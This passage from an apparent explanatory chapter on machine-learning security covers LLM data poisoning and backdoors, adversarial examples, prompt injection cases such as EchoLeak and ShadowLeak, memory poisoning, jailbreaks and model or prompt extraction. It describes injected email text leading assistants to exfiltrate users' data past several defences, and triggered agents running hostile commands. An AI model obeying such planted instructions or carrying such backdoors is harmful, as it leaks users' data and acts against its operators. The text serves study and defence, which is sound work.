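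At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the finished set has to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with software that posts comments automatically. The rate is probably an overestimate, since the researchers inserted comments into stored copies of pages, and live sites may block automated posting. They also tested only one developer's filters. Poisoned advertisements failed altogether, because the page text that crawlers extract doesn't include the content of advertisements.

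### The 250-document study

The target of 250 documents comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which reports the largest poisoning experiment published up to that time. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute released it in October 2025. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would mean planting an unrealistic amount of text. The paper tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

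The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The standard amount of training data was about 20 tokens per parameter, or 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

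Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, and then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. To measure the effect, the researchers gave each model 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was visibly degraded.

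With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size by the end of training, and the models wrote normally without the trigger. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's data and 0.00016% of the largest's. This twentyfold difference had no clear effect on the result.

The backdoor also appeared after models had read about the same number of poisoned documents. According to Anthropic's charts, models that received 500 such documents began to respond to the trigger about a quarter of the way through training, while those that received 250 mostly took until the middle or later. By then, models in both groups had read between 100 and 250 of them. In the toy spam filter, a single poisoned message would have been enough because the arithmetic fits every example exactly. A neural network changes its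 parameters in small steps, and Souly and colleagues suspect that it needs a certain number of steps on poisoned data to learn the association.

They checked the finding in other settings. They taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German at a trigger, varying the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. Again, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their percentage. Then they fine-tuned two finished chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing Llama's clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the share of triggered requests the model complied with.

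The well-known document count applies only to the experiment that trained models from scratch, and the behaviour planted there was gibberish, which an operator would notice at once. The researchers didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial models, so assuming that the count stays constant at commercial scale is an extrapolation. Anthropic said it remained an open question whether the result would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also pointed out that the difficulty for attackers was getting a particular document into the training set, not producing enough documents, and that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could always make that page longer.

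### Backdoors that do something worse

A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether poisoning could cause a much more harmful behaviour, in which an agent downloads and runs a hostile program whenever the trigger appears. The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used only clean data to train the models into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a user's computer.

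In the most effective version, the trigger was ordinary text that would appear on the intended victim's computers anyway, and the poisoned documents stated the rule in plain prose, like technical documentation. The largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts. This measure is lenient, since an average success rate of about 8% per try could produce the same figure. The researchers defend it by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. When the trigger was a rare string planted in something the agent reads, the figure was 10.5%.

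The backdoor was hard to detect during development. It barely showed after the first stage of training, because the model hadn't yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. It emerged when fine-tuning on clean data taught the model that format. Standard tests after the first stage didn't reveal it either, since the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

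Larger models were more vulnerable. On the same 32-try measure, the smallest model ran the command on 13.1% of prompts and the mid-sized one on 51.9%. It is unknown whether this trend continues in much larger models.

Even combined with the 2025 study, these results don't show that 250 documents can make an agent run hostile code. The 0.1% that Hu and colleagues used amounts to roughly 500,000 documents. In a single run with 2,500 documents and the rare-string trigger, the agent ran the command on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% at the full dose. The dose clearly mattered, though 1.4% may be enough for a patient attacker.

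"Near-constant" therefore means that the number of poisoned examples an attack needs changes little as clean data is added, but that number varies a great deal between attacks. *SilentCall* (2026) covers 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, in which the attacker wanted an agent to make hidden tool calls. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. But when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model also misbehaved without the trigger, which made it easy to catch.

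*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes attacks on adapters, small add-on files that adjust a base model for one job. The attacks worked reliably with as few as 23 poisoned examples on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 15 on a model with 7 billion.

### Labels, fine-tuning data and downloaded models

The spam attacker in the toy example controlled both the messages and their labels. Annotators and contractors who write or label fine-tuning data have similar access, and a developer who doesn't check their work is trusting all of them. Souly and colleagues consider infiltration of this workforce possible but note that researchers have studied its practicality much less than that of planting text on the web. Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to change the labels. In the 2023 image attack, the researchers looked for lapsed domains whose pictures already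 had the captions they wanted, and replaced only the pictures.

The experiments with Llama suggest that diluting poisoned data with more clean examples does little, even though fine-tuning sets are small. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that dilution can even strengthen the poison's effect. The evidence comes from small models and mostly harmless traits, such as a liking for owls, so it is more a reason to distrust dilution than a forecast for commercial systems.

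Somebody who publishes a base model has more power than any of these people. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that most research on defences assumes an outsider who can poison 5% of the data or less, while a malicious model builder can poison all of it. The builder can also insert a backdoor without poisoning any data. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, planted triggered behaviour in already trained models by changing a small number of parameters. An attacker could do this to a popular free model and upload the altered copy under a plausible name. An organisation that downloads the copy gets the backdoor immediately but sees its effect only when the trigger appears.

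Testing a downloaded model before adapting it may not reveal an attack. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions work by Gloaguen and colleagues in which fine-tuning itself was the trigger. Such a model would pass inspection on arrival and start to misbehave after the customer's engineers had trained it on their own clean data.

### Systems that learn from their users

When a developer retrains a model on users' ratings, every user who rates answers contributes a little to the training data. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can only write prompts and vote answers up or down. The attacker writes prompts that the model sometimes answers truthfully and sometimes with a particular falsehood, and votes for the falsehood. The votes have no effect until the developer retrains the model on them. The model then becomes more likely to state the falsehood in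 other conversations, with any user.

With a few hundred such interactions, the researchers got models to assert facts about imaginary animals, repeat false financial news and write insecure code. To find the attack's upper limit, they gave the attacker direct access to the training set and poisoned 200 of its 2,000 examples. The model then chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions, while its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. Ordinary users don't have that access. The experiments also simulated the retraining, and a real company may discard suspicious votes or give little weight to any one account.

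The best-known case of users corrupting a chatbot is Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay imitated a young American woman, and Microsoft said it would get smarter as people talked to it. Within a day users had it posting racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Peter Lee, a Microsoft executive, apologised on the company's blog and blamed a coordinated attack by a small group of people who had exploited a vulnerability.

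Tay is only partly an example of poisoning, though it is often cited as the standard one. Users produced some of the worst posts by telling the bot to repeat what they said, which didn't require it to learn anything. Other offensive replies came without such a request and look more like learning. Microsoft published little technical detail, so outsiders can't say how much of the damage was lasting. In either case the attackers needed only a Twitter account, and they saw the effect within hours because no one at Microsoft checked what the bot picked up before it used it.

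### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. Few people seem to read them. In early 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, suggested that the sites might be meant for the crawlers that collect text for AI companies. That March, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the network in about a third of their answers to its test questions.

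Many chatbots search the web before they answer, and several of those in the test cited Pravda articles. A citation shows that the software found a page when the user asked the question, but not whether the model was trained on it. The results therefore did not justify headlines claiming that Russia had poisoned the models' training data. Later in 2025, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues found much lower figures in a study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. About 5% of answers repeated the disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, mostly on obscure questions for which a search found little else.

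An operator can separate the two explanations by asking the same question with web search switched off. If the false claim disappears, the chatbot was probably retrieving it. A claim that first appeared after the model's training ended also can't have come from training. The distinction matters because an operator can block websites from search results the same day, but blocking them won't remove a claim the model learned in training.

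Pravda articles may well have entered training sets too, since they are on the open web. Developers of commercial models rarely publish what they train on, so outsiders have little way to check, and finding the articles in a training set wouldn't show that they affected the model. The closest experimental evidence comes from Graf and colleagues, who planted text favouring one company over a rival, with no trigger, in 0.1% of the training data. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, this raised the preference for the favoured company by 19 percentage points. Only 2.6 points of that increase remained after fine-tuning on clean data, and larger models generally kept less of the effect than small ones.

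Hu and colleagues found the opposite for their backdoor, which grew stronger with size. The likely reason, as with the spam filter, is that a general opinion about car makers has to compete with everything else about cars in the training data, while clean data hardly ever contradicts a rule about a rare trigger. If so, mass propaganda poisons a model less efficiently than its volume suggests, at least on subjects that many other people write about.

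### Finding poison and getting rid of it

Ordinary testing can't reliably find a backdoor, for the same reason that the spam filter passed its test. A defender has to look for the trigger, inspect the parameters or check the data.

A random search is very unlikely to find the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues designed a scanner that samples text freely from a suspect model, in the hope that the output will include poisoned training data the model has memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests this idea on a model whose trigger was a fan's obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor. This was a hard case for the scanner, because a trigger made up of a topic and a tone probably leaves less to memorise than a fixed string does.

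A defender is much better off with examples labelled by whether they set off the backdoor. In the experiments in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), a defender could learn the trigger rule from about as many correctly labelled examples as the attacker had needed to plant it. But labelling them requires knowing which inputs set off the backdoor, and finding that out is most of the defender's work.

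Inspecting a model's parameters can reveal a backdoor, but an attacker who knows about the inspection can evade it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a method that examines a fine-tuned model without running it. In tests on two small language models, the method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. The researchers then tried an adaptive attack, meaning one designed around a specific defence, in which they trained the models so as to hide the trigger from the scan. The method found none of these 16 backdoors, which were as effective as the ordinary ones.

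False alarms are the other difficulty. Tanveer ran a scanner on 22 models, five of which had backdoors. It labeled four of the five "backdoored" and put the fifth in a milder category, "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models. A "backdoored" verdict from this scanner is therefore informative, but a "suspicious" one is too broad to act on.

Checks on the origin of data have a more modest purpose and are easier to justify. Hashes, which official data-security guidance also recommends, prove that a file is the one the curator collected, but not that it was clean when it was collected. For web text, Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing snapshots of a page to find what outsiders have added.

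Filters are somewhat more useful than Hu and colleagues suggest. They are pessimistic because so little poison is needed that a filter would have to catch nearly all of it. But if an additional filter caught 99% of poisoned pages, an attacker who had to try 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training data would now have to try 19 million, and a campaign that large is much harder to hide. Poisoning would still be possible, but it would be beyond the means of many attackers. However, a 99% catch rate would be hard to reach against poison written as ordinary prose.

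Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor, but not reliably. In the language-switching experiment, it gradually weakened the backdoor at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data. The agent backdoor survived three further stages of clean training almost intact. The reliable fix is to remove the poisoned data and retrain from scratch, but this requires knowing which data to remove and is very expensive for a large model. A company that downloaded the model usually has neither the data nor the money, so its realistic options are to replace the model or restrict what the system around it can do.

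### One poisoned source, many models

Reuse of training data makes these attacks worse. Graf and colleagues report that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the available documents in Dolma 3, a public training set for language models, and all of those in two others, DCLM and FineWeb. A page that gets into Common Crawl could therefore end up in the training data of every model trained on any of the three. Image data is reused in a similar way. Carlini and colleagues noticed that people seldom downloaded the biggest datasets whole and mostly used smaller collections drawn from them, whose users may not know where the pictures originally came from. Militaries that pool their training data face the same risk.

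Downloaded base models spread damage in the same way. Companies that build on the same tampered model can't detect the problem by comparing their systems' outputs, because the outputs will match. If a firm trains two models on the same dataset as a safeguard, both may have the same backdoor.

Systems descended from the same poisoned archive will not all be equally vulnerable, because developers filter the archive differently and later training weakens some planted behaviour. The attacker must also get the trigger into each system's input, unless it occurs there naturally. Once triggered, a model can do harm only with the tools and files its operator has given it. A poisoned mail assistant that can send messages is a serious problem, whereas the same model in a program that only sorts mail into folders may do little more than misfile messages.

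## Attacks after deployment

An attacker with no access to the training can still use evasion, prompt injection or extraction against the finished model. These attacks don't change the model's parameters, so inspecting the model afterwards would show no changes.

### Why tiny changes add up

The simplest model to evade is a linear one, which adds up weighted features as the toy spam filter did:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

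The x's are the d features, for example the brightness of each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Training sets the weights w and the constant b. Suppose the model answers "castle" whenever the score s is above zero.

An attacker who can change each feature by at most ε should raise every feature that has a positive weight and lower every feature that has a negative one. Every change then pushes the score up, and the total shift is

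ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

With 1,000 features, a mean absolute weight of 0.1 and ε = 0.02, changing one pixel moves the score by 0.002 on average. Changing all of them moves it by 0.02 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 2.0. A picture that scored −1.5 now scores 0.5, and the model classifies it as a castle. In an ordinary digital image with 256 levels of brightness, the attacker has changed each pixel by about five levels.

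Random noise of the same size does very little, because about half of the changes raise the score and the rest lower it. If all the weights have the same absolute value, the typical shift is 0.02 × 0.1 × √1,000, or about 0.06. The attack shifts the score about 32 times as much, so a company that tests its classifier on grainy photographs learns almost nothing about how the classifier would perform under attack.

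Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) and tested it on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The model got 1.6% of the original digits wrong and 99% of the altered ones. The changes, of up to 0.25 per pixel, were easy to see, but people could still read the digits.

A neural network doesn't have one fixed weight per pixel. It does have a slope for each pixel, which is the rate at which the score rises as that pixel gets brighter. The attacker can use the slopes in place of the weights:

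shift ≈ ε × Σ |∂s/∂xᵢ|

This is only an approximation, because the slopes change as the picture changes. Stronger attacks therefore take many small steps and recalculate the slopes each time. Anyone with a copy of the model can do this with little computing power, because the calculation uses the same method that developers use for training. An attacker without a copy has to work on a substitute model or learn from repeated queries.

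Goodfellow and colleagues' neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training it on digits with random noise left the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. Training it on deliberately altered digits lowered the rate to 17.9%, but they tested it with the same one-step attack they had used in training.

### How far the linear explanation goes

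Goodfellow and colleagues thought neural networks were vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. Developers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that, in a direct test, an original image and its altered version did not lie in the same linear region of the network. The network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The strict version of the explanation is therefore wrong, although attackers can still use its arithmetic to find a direction that works.

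If the average weight stays constant, the shift grows in proportion to the number of features, d. In practice, developers start training with smaller weights when there are more inputs, which slows the growth. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that in many standard networks the sum of the slopes grows as √d before training begins. At that rate, doubling an image's width and height, which quadruples the number of pixels, would double the shift.

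That proof covers untrained networks, but experiments on trained ones suggest the same. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank photographs to several sizes, which changed the number of pixels but not the subject. The larger the image, the smaller the distortion an attacker needed for a given success rate, even against networks hardened against attack. Forcing a particular wrong label took only slightly more distortion than causing any error, and the difference narrowed as the images grew.

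Their results also bear on Comiter's claim that the weakness is inherent. Some theorists have proved that every classifier can be attacked this way if each class of image is spread smoothly enough through the space of all possible images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real classes become more tightly concentrated as resolution rises, which breaks that assumption, so a robust classifier may be possible in principle. But the networks they tested still became easier to attack at higher resolutions, and they did not determine whether the geometry of the data or the design of the networks is the cause.

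### From pixels to printed objects

An attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign has less control than one who uploads an image file and can set every pixel, because the sticker's appearance in the image also depends on how the camera captures it. *AdvScene* (2026) lists viewpoint, lighting, distance, printing flaws and sensor noise among the things that a physical attack has to survive. Attackers deal with this by simulating many such conditions and choosing a pattern that works well on average. Unlike digital attackers, they don't need to make the change invisible, because drivers often see stickers and graffiti on signs and ignore them.

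An attack that works well on digital images can work poorly on printed ones. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) printed and scanned 144,000 altered images of the bubbles that voters fill in on ballots. The types of attack that worked best on the digital images differed from those that worked best on paper. For some models, the best printed attack concentrated its changes in fewer pixels, perhaps because printing and scanning destroy very faint changes.

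Larger printed patterns are unreliable too. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) calls their performance erratic and suggests that ambient light and losses in the camera are partly responsible. However, a more recent paper on three-dimensional camouflage, *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026), says that better simulation has largely solved the problem of changing conditions, and that the main remaining obstacle is transfer to unfamiliar models.

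Attacks mostly failed to transfer in the largest test on commercial cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, used published methods and publicly available models to build patterns that hide a road sign from a camera. They tested the patterns on stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs, using four car models from best-selling US brands. Of 30 combinations of sign, method, public model and car, 28 had no effect, though an attack that did work could work every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

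The figure was low partly because the cars' software, outside the vision model, kept each detected sign in memory until the car had passed it. To hide a sign, an attacker therefore has to fool the model at every moment when it might detect the sign. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance at each, it succeeds on only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of approaches. Making the car see a sign that isn't there is easier, because one false detection is enough. An attack with an independent 10% chance at each of the ten moments would succeed on 65% of approaches.

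Successive video frames are not really independent, so these figures are only illustrative. But in experiments, when Wang and colleagues accounted for the memory, some attacks with reported success rates of roughly 50% to 90% dropped to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access. The researchers didn't name the cars, so the result is hard for others to check. It is still a strong reason to measure attacks on the whole system, as Lohn's example of a car with radar also suggested.

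Attackers outside the laboratory often use simple tricks instead of mathematical methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which are fake websites built to steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to evade it, using techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring images. The sample left out pages that had fooled the detector completely, so it can't be used to calculate how often evasion succeeds.

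### Why a language model can't firmly separate instructions from data

As the mail assistant showed, a language model receives instructions and data in one stream, and all of it affects the probability of the next token:

P(next token | operator's instructions, user's request, retrieved text, answer so far)

Developers insert markers to show where each part of the model's input begins, but the markers are also tokens, and the model has learned what they mean from examples. The markers make the model less likely to follow instructions in a stranger's email, but it still can.

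A summary has to depend on the email, so the email's influence can't be removed altogether. Software also can't reliably identify instructions by their wording. "Please send the report to Anna" is information if the user wants a summary, but an instruction if the user has told the assistant to handle any requests in the email. The model has to infer which the user wants from the same stream of text that contains the email.

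Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, recommend labelling text from outside the organisation and telling the model never to carry out commands found in it. They call this a hard separation, but that overstates the protection, because the model reads both the label and the rule as text.

Users can also exploit this lack of separation to get a model to produce something its owner has forbidden. Vassilev and colleagues give two reasons why these attacks, called jailbreaks, succeed. First, developers train models both to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, and an attacker can write a request that makes these aims conflict. Second, safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than the rest of the training, so a model may understand a request in an unusual form but not have learned to refuse it.

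### EchoLeak: from an email to a data leak

Injected text does no harm until the system acts on it. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw that could lead Microsoft 365 Copilot to act on text injected through a single email. Copilot is an assistant built into Microsoft's office software that can search a user's email and files. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft.

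The attacker only had to send an employee an email, and needed no account at the victim's organisation or access to Copilot. The employee didn't have to open the email. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, the software might retrieve the email along with genuine documents and pass everything to the model. The email contained instructions for the model to find sensitive information and put it into a web address in its answer. The employee's software then contacted that address automatically, as it would to load an image, which sent the information to the attacker.

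Microsoft had defences at several points along this path. A classifier checked incoming text for injected instructions, but the researchers had worded the email as a request to a human reader. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed the form of link the researchers used. A third control limited which servers the application could contact, and they got round it by sending the request through an approved Microsoft service.

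Only the first of these defences depended on interpreting the meaning of text. The other two were conventional controls on where data could go. If either had worked, the information would not have leaked automatically, even though the model had followed the attacker's instructions. EchoLeak was therefore as much a failure of the whole system as of the model.

An earlier attack on the same product worked only if the victim clicked a link. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes the flaw it used, which a researcher discovered in February 2024. An email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in the link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, and six months later Aim Security's researchers had found a way to get data out without a click.

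Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, before the public announcement in June, and customers didn't have to do anything. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the company gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both scores describe what an attacker could have done, but Microsoft reported no known use of the flaw against customers.

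Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, which is fair in that it worked on a commercial product. But researchers carried it out, so it is evidence that attacks on widely used systems can succeed, not that this one harmed anyone.

### More tools, more damage

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* breaks EchoLeak down into four parts, and the leak needed all of them: an email from an attacker, access to the organisation's content, a model that followed instructions in retrieved text, and a way to send data out. If Copilot could have read only the attacker's email, there would have been nothing for the attacker to steal. Without a way to send data out, Copilot could still have misled the employee, but it could not have delivered the data to the attacker.

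Each new permission can give attackers more routes from hostile text to a harmful action. If outsiders can write to four of the sources that an assistant reads, and the assistant can take five kinds of action, there are 20 such routes. A sixth kind of action adds four more, because text from any of the four sources might trigger it. Some actions, such as making a payment or running a command, matter more than others because they can do damage before anybody reads the result.

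How serious a prompt injection is also depends on what the user can access. Copilot could read whatever its user could open, so the same email would have been worth much more to an attacker in a finance director's inbox than in a trainee's. The model may be identical in both cases, so an operator can't judge the severity just by testing the model.

The risk is even greater with agents, which carry out a task in many steps. An agent's software acts on the model's output, for example by opening a web page or running a program, and feeds the result back to the model as new input. Hostile text on one page can therefore affect every later step, including which pages the agent reads next. A person who checks only the final answer may never see the steps that led to it.

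The victim's monitoring can also miss these attacks. ShadowLeak, a related attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, used hidden instructions in an email to make the agent look for sensitive data in a connected Gmail account and send it to an attacker's web address. OpenAI's servers made the outgoing request, so it might not appear in the victim's browser or company network logs. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and it was gone by early August. As with EchoLeak, there was no evidence of a campaign against real victims.

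### When a planted instruction outlives the session

In a simple chatbot, an injected instruction disappears when the conversation ends. Many assistants now keep notes about their users, such as preferences, facts and unfinished tasks, and the software adds relevant notes to the model's input in later conversations. In *memory poisoning*, an attacker gets a false fact or an instruction into those notes, so it can return in later conversations without the email or web page that first carried it.

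In February 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that instructions hidden in a document could make Google's Gemini store false information about a user. The assistant stored it only after the user had made a later, innocent reply. Google rated the risk as low because the attack needed the user's participation and the system notified users when it saved a memory. The notice is a safeguard, but it depends on users reading it and recognising that something is wrong.

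Memory poisoning is hard to investigate because its effects can be delayed. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the IT company Conscia warns that an assistant might act on a planted memory weeks later, in a conversation that doesn't involve the attacker. By then, the email that planted the memory may be long gone. Kasabji also points out that testing an assistant in a single sitting reveals little about how it will behave after weeks of accumulated memories.

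Kasabji and most of the others IT Pro quotes work for companies that sell security products or services, so they have a commercial interest in new threats. Even so, Kasabji says security researchers, rather than criminals, have carried out most of the known attacks. An operator should treat memory poisoning as a demonstrated weakness with little record of harm so far.

A poisoned memory is easier to remove than a backdoor in a model's parameters, because it is stored text that somebody can delete. Finding it first can be hard, because most stored memories look like ordinary statements about the user. The search is easier if the software has recorded where each memory came from and when.

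### Copying a model from its answers

An attacker can learn a little about a model from every answer it gives. If the model is linear and returns exact scores, simple algebra is enough to recover all its weights and its constant b. An input with every feature set to zero returns b. An input with only the first feature set to 1 returns w₁ + b, and subtracting b leaves the first weight, w₁. Repeating this for each of the d features takes d + 1 queries in total, so a model with 1,000 features can be copied with 1,001 queries. If each query cost a tenth of a cent, the copy would cost about a dollar.

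Larger models are much harder to copy exactly. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers have shown exact extraction to be impossible in general, and that even recovering a model that always gives the same answers as the original takes a prohibitive amount of computation. A thief rarely needs either. Thieves usually send the model many inputs, record its answers and train a substitute on them. The substitute will be least reliable on the kinds of questions the thief didn't ask, but it may do most of the original's job.

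Partial extraction has also worked on commercial language models. Carlini and other researchers used carefully chosen queries to recover the size of an internal layer, which the companies had not published, and most of the information in one layer of parameters. This is far less than a working copy would require, but it shows that an interface meant only to answer questions can reveal facts about the model.

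Copying a model, known as extraction, lets a thief offer a cheaper product, because the thief avoids some of the cost of collecting data and working out how to train the model. A copy also makes further attacks easier. Evasion needs the model's weights or slopes, which a black-box customer can't see, but an attacker who has built a good substitute can use it to calculate them and hope the resulting attack also works on the original. Vassilev and colleagues say that extraction is often a step towards another attack of this kind.

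### Recovering training data

Models also memorise some of their training data. A language model trained on the same paragraph many times may have learned to continue it word for word, so an attacker who supplies the opening may recover what follows. Vassilev and colleagues describe researchers who gave a model one sentence from a New York Times article and recovered further fragments one at a time. Attackers are likely to extract more when they already know more, and larger models tend to memorise more.

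A model also invents plausible text, so the attacker has to separate memories from inventions. One method generates a large number of passages and then applies a membership test. In its simplest form, the test compares the model's loss on a passage with its average loss on training examples:

guess "in the training data" if ℓ(passage) < average training loss

This is the general form of the attack that could reveal a patient's presence in Lohn's medical example. It is sometimes wrong, because a common phrase may be easy for a model to predict even if that particular document wasn't in its training data. Vassilev and colleagues also mention tests where some models revealed personal details such as email addresses at rates above 8%, though the models sometimes attached the details to the wrong person. A criminal who can check such answers elsewhere may still find them useful.

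A "reconstruction" attack on an image model may recover less than the term implies. An early attack on classifiers produced pictures that resembled a typical member of a class, but couldn't recover the actual training images. Later methods have recovered individual examples, though some assumed that the attacker already knew all the rest of the training data. These results are a warning about what a model can contain, but they are weaker evidence of what an ordinary customer could extract from it.

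Theoretical work that Vassilev and colleagues cite suggests that models must memorise some training data to reach the best accuracy, at least on certain tasks. Differential privacy, which adds carefully measured noise during training, limits how much anyone can learn about a single record, but usually makes the model less accurate. It protects the training data but does not stop someone copying the model.

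The easiest material to extract from a language model may be in its input rather than its training data. Operators often include confidential instructions and passages from private documents in that input. In one set of tests, a few fixed queries recovered more than 60% of the hidden instructions for certain combinations of model and data set. A company that connects a chatbot to a customer database should assume that users can get the chatbot to repeat any record the software retrieves for them.

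### Running up the bill

Some attackers only want to waste computing resources. With only a customer's access, they can look for inputs that make a model use unusually large amounts of time or energy. For a language model, the simplest measure of this waste is the length of the output. If a normal answer takes 500 tokens and an attacker can provoke one of 50,000, each hostile request produces as much output as 100 normal ones. An operator that pays by the token gets a larger bill, and one with fixed capacity serves its other users more slowly. Agents are more exposed because a single request can start a long series of steps. Limits on length, time and spending contain most of this damage, so it is usually less of a worry than a leak.

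### Where the line between training and deployment blurs

Some systems continue to train on the inputs they receive after deployment. Around the time of the Tay episode in 2016, attackers sent millions of emails in several attempts to poison Gmail's spam filter, so that later malicious messages would get through. Vassilev and colleagues also mention VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files and learns from them. Someone submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family and caused the service to misclassify it. In both cases, the attackers targeted the training using only the access of an ordinary user.

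Retrieval stores are collections of documents that software searches for passages to add to a model's input. They also blur the line between attacks on training data and attacks on a model's input. A malicious page in a company's internal wiki isn't training data, because it doesn't change any parameters, but it can stay there for years and affect every employee whose question brings it up. Deleting the page may not be enough if an assistant has already copied its contents into a summary or a user's stored memories.

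An operator mainly needs to know where the attack left something behind. Stored text has its own column in the table because planting it takes as little access as an ordinary injection, yet it can last almost as long as a backdoor.

| | Attacks during training | Attacks through a single input or the model's answers | Text planted in memory or a retrieval store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Some control over the data, labels, code or parameters | The ability to send an input, or to leave one where the system will read it; extraction also needs the answers | The ability to get text into something the system stores, often through an email, web page or shared document |
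| Timing | Before release or before the next retraining; the effect may come months later | The effect usually follows as soon as the system processes the input; extraction may take many queries | The effect comes whenever a later request brings the text back |
| Number of victims | Potentially everyone who uses the model or a copy of it | Often one user or vehicle at a time, but many if the same input works widely; a leak can expose many people's records | One user if the memory is personal, or everyone who uses a shared store |
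| Visibility | Low for a backdoor, which ordinary tests miss; higher for general damage | Varies: a wrong label may be obvious, while extraction can look like normal use | Low, because cause and effect may be weeks apart |
| Can the operator undo the damage? | Only by retraining or replacing the model, in most cases | The operator can block the input and correct some decisions, but can't recover leaked data, and the model keeps its weakness | The operator can delete the text after finding it, but can't always reverse what the system has already done |

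## How attackers find weaknesses, and why defended systems are probed again

An attacker rarely knows in advance which altered photograph or planted email will work, so the attacker tries one, observes what the system does, changes the input and tries again. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes most strong attacks on language models as a loop in which the attacker proposes some inputs, scores how close each one came to the goal, keeps the best, and uses them to propose more. Either a program or a person typing into a chat window can run this loop.

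### What each kind of answer is worth

The speed of the search depends on what the system returns. If a linear classifier that labels 1,000-pixel pictures "castle" or "not castle" returns its exact score, an attacker can work out all its weights with about 1,000 queries, using the algebra described earlier.

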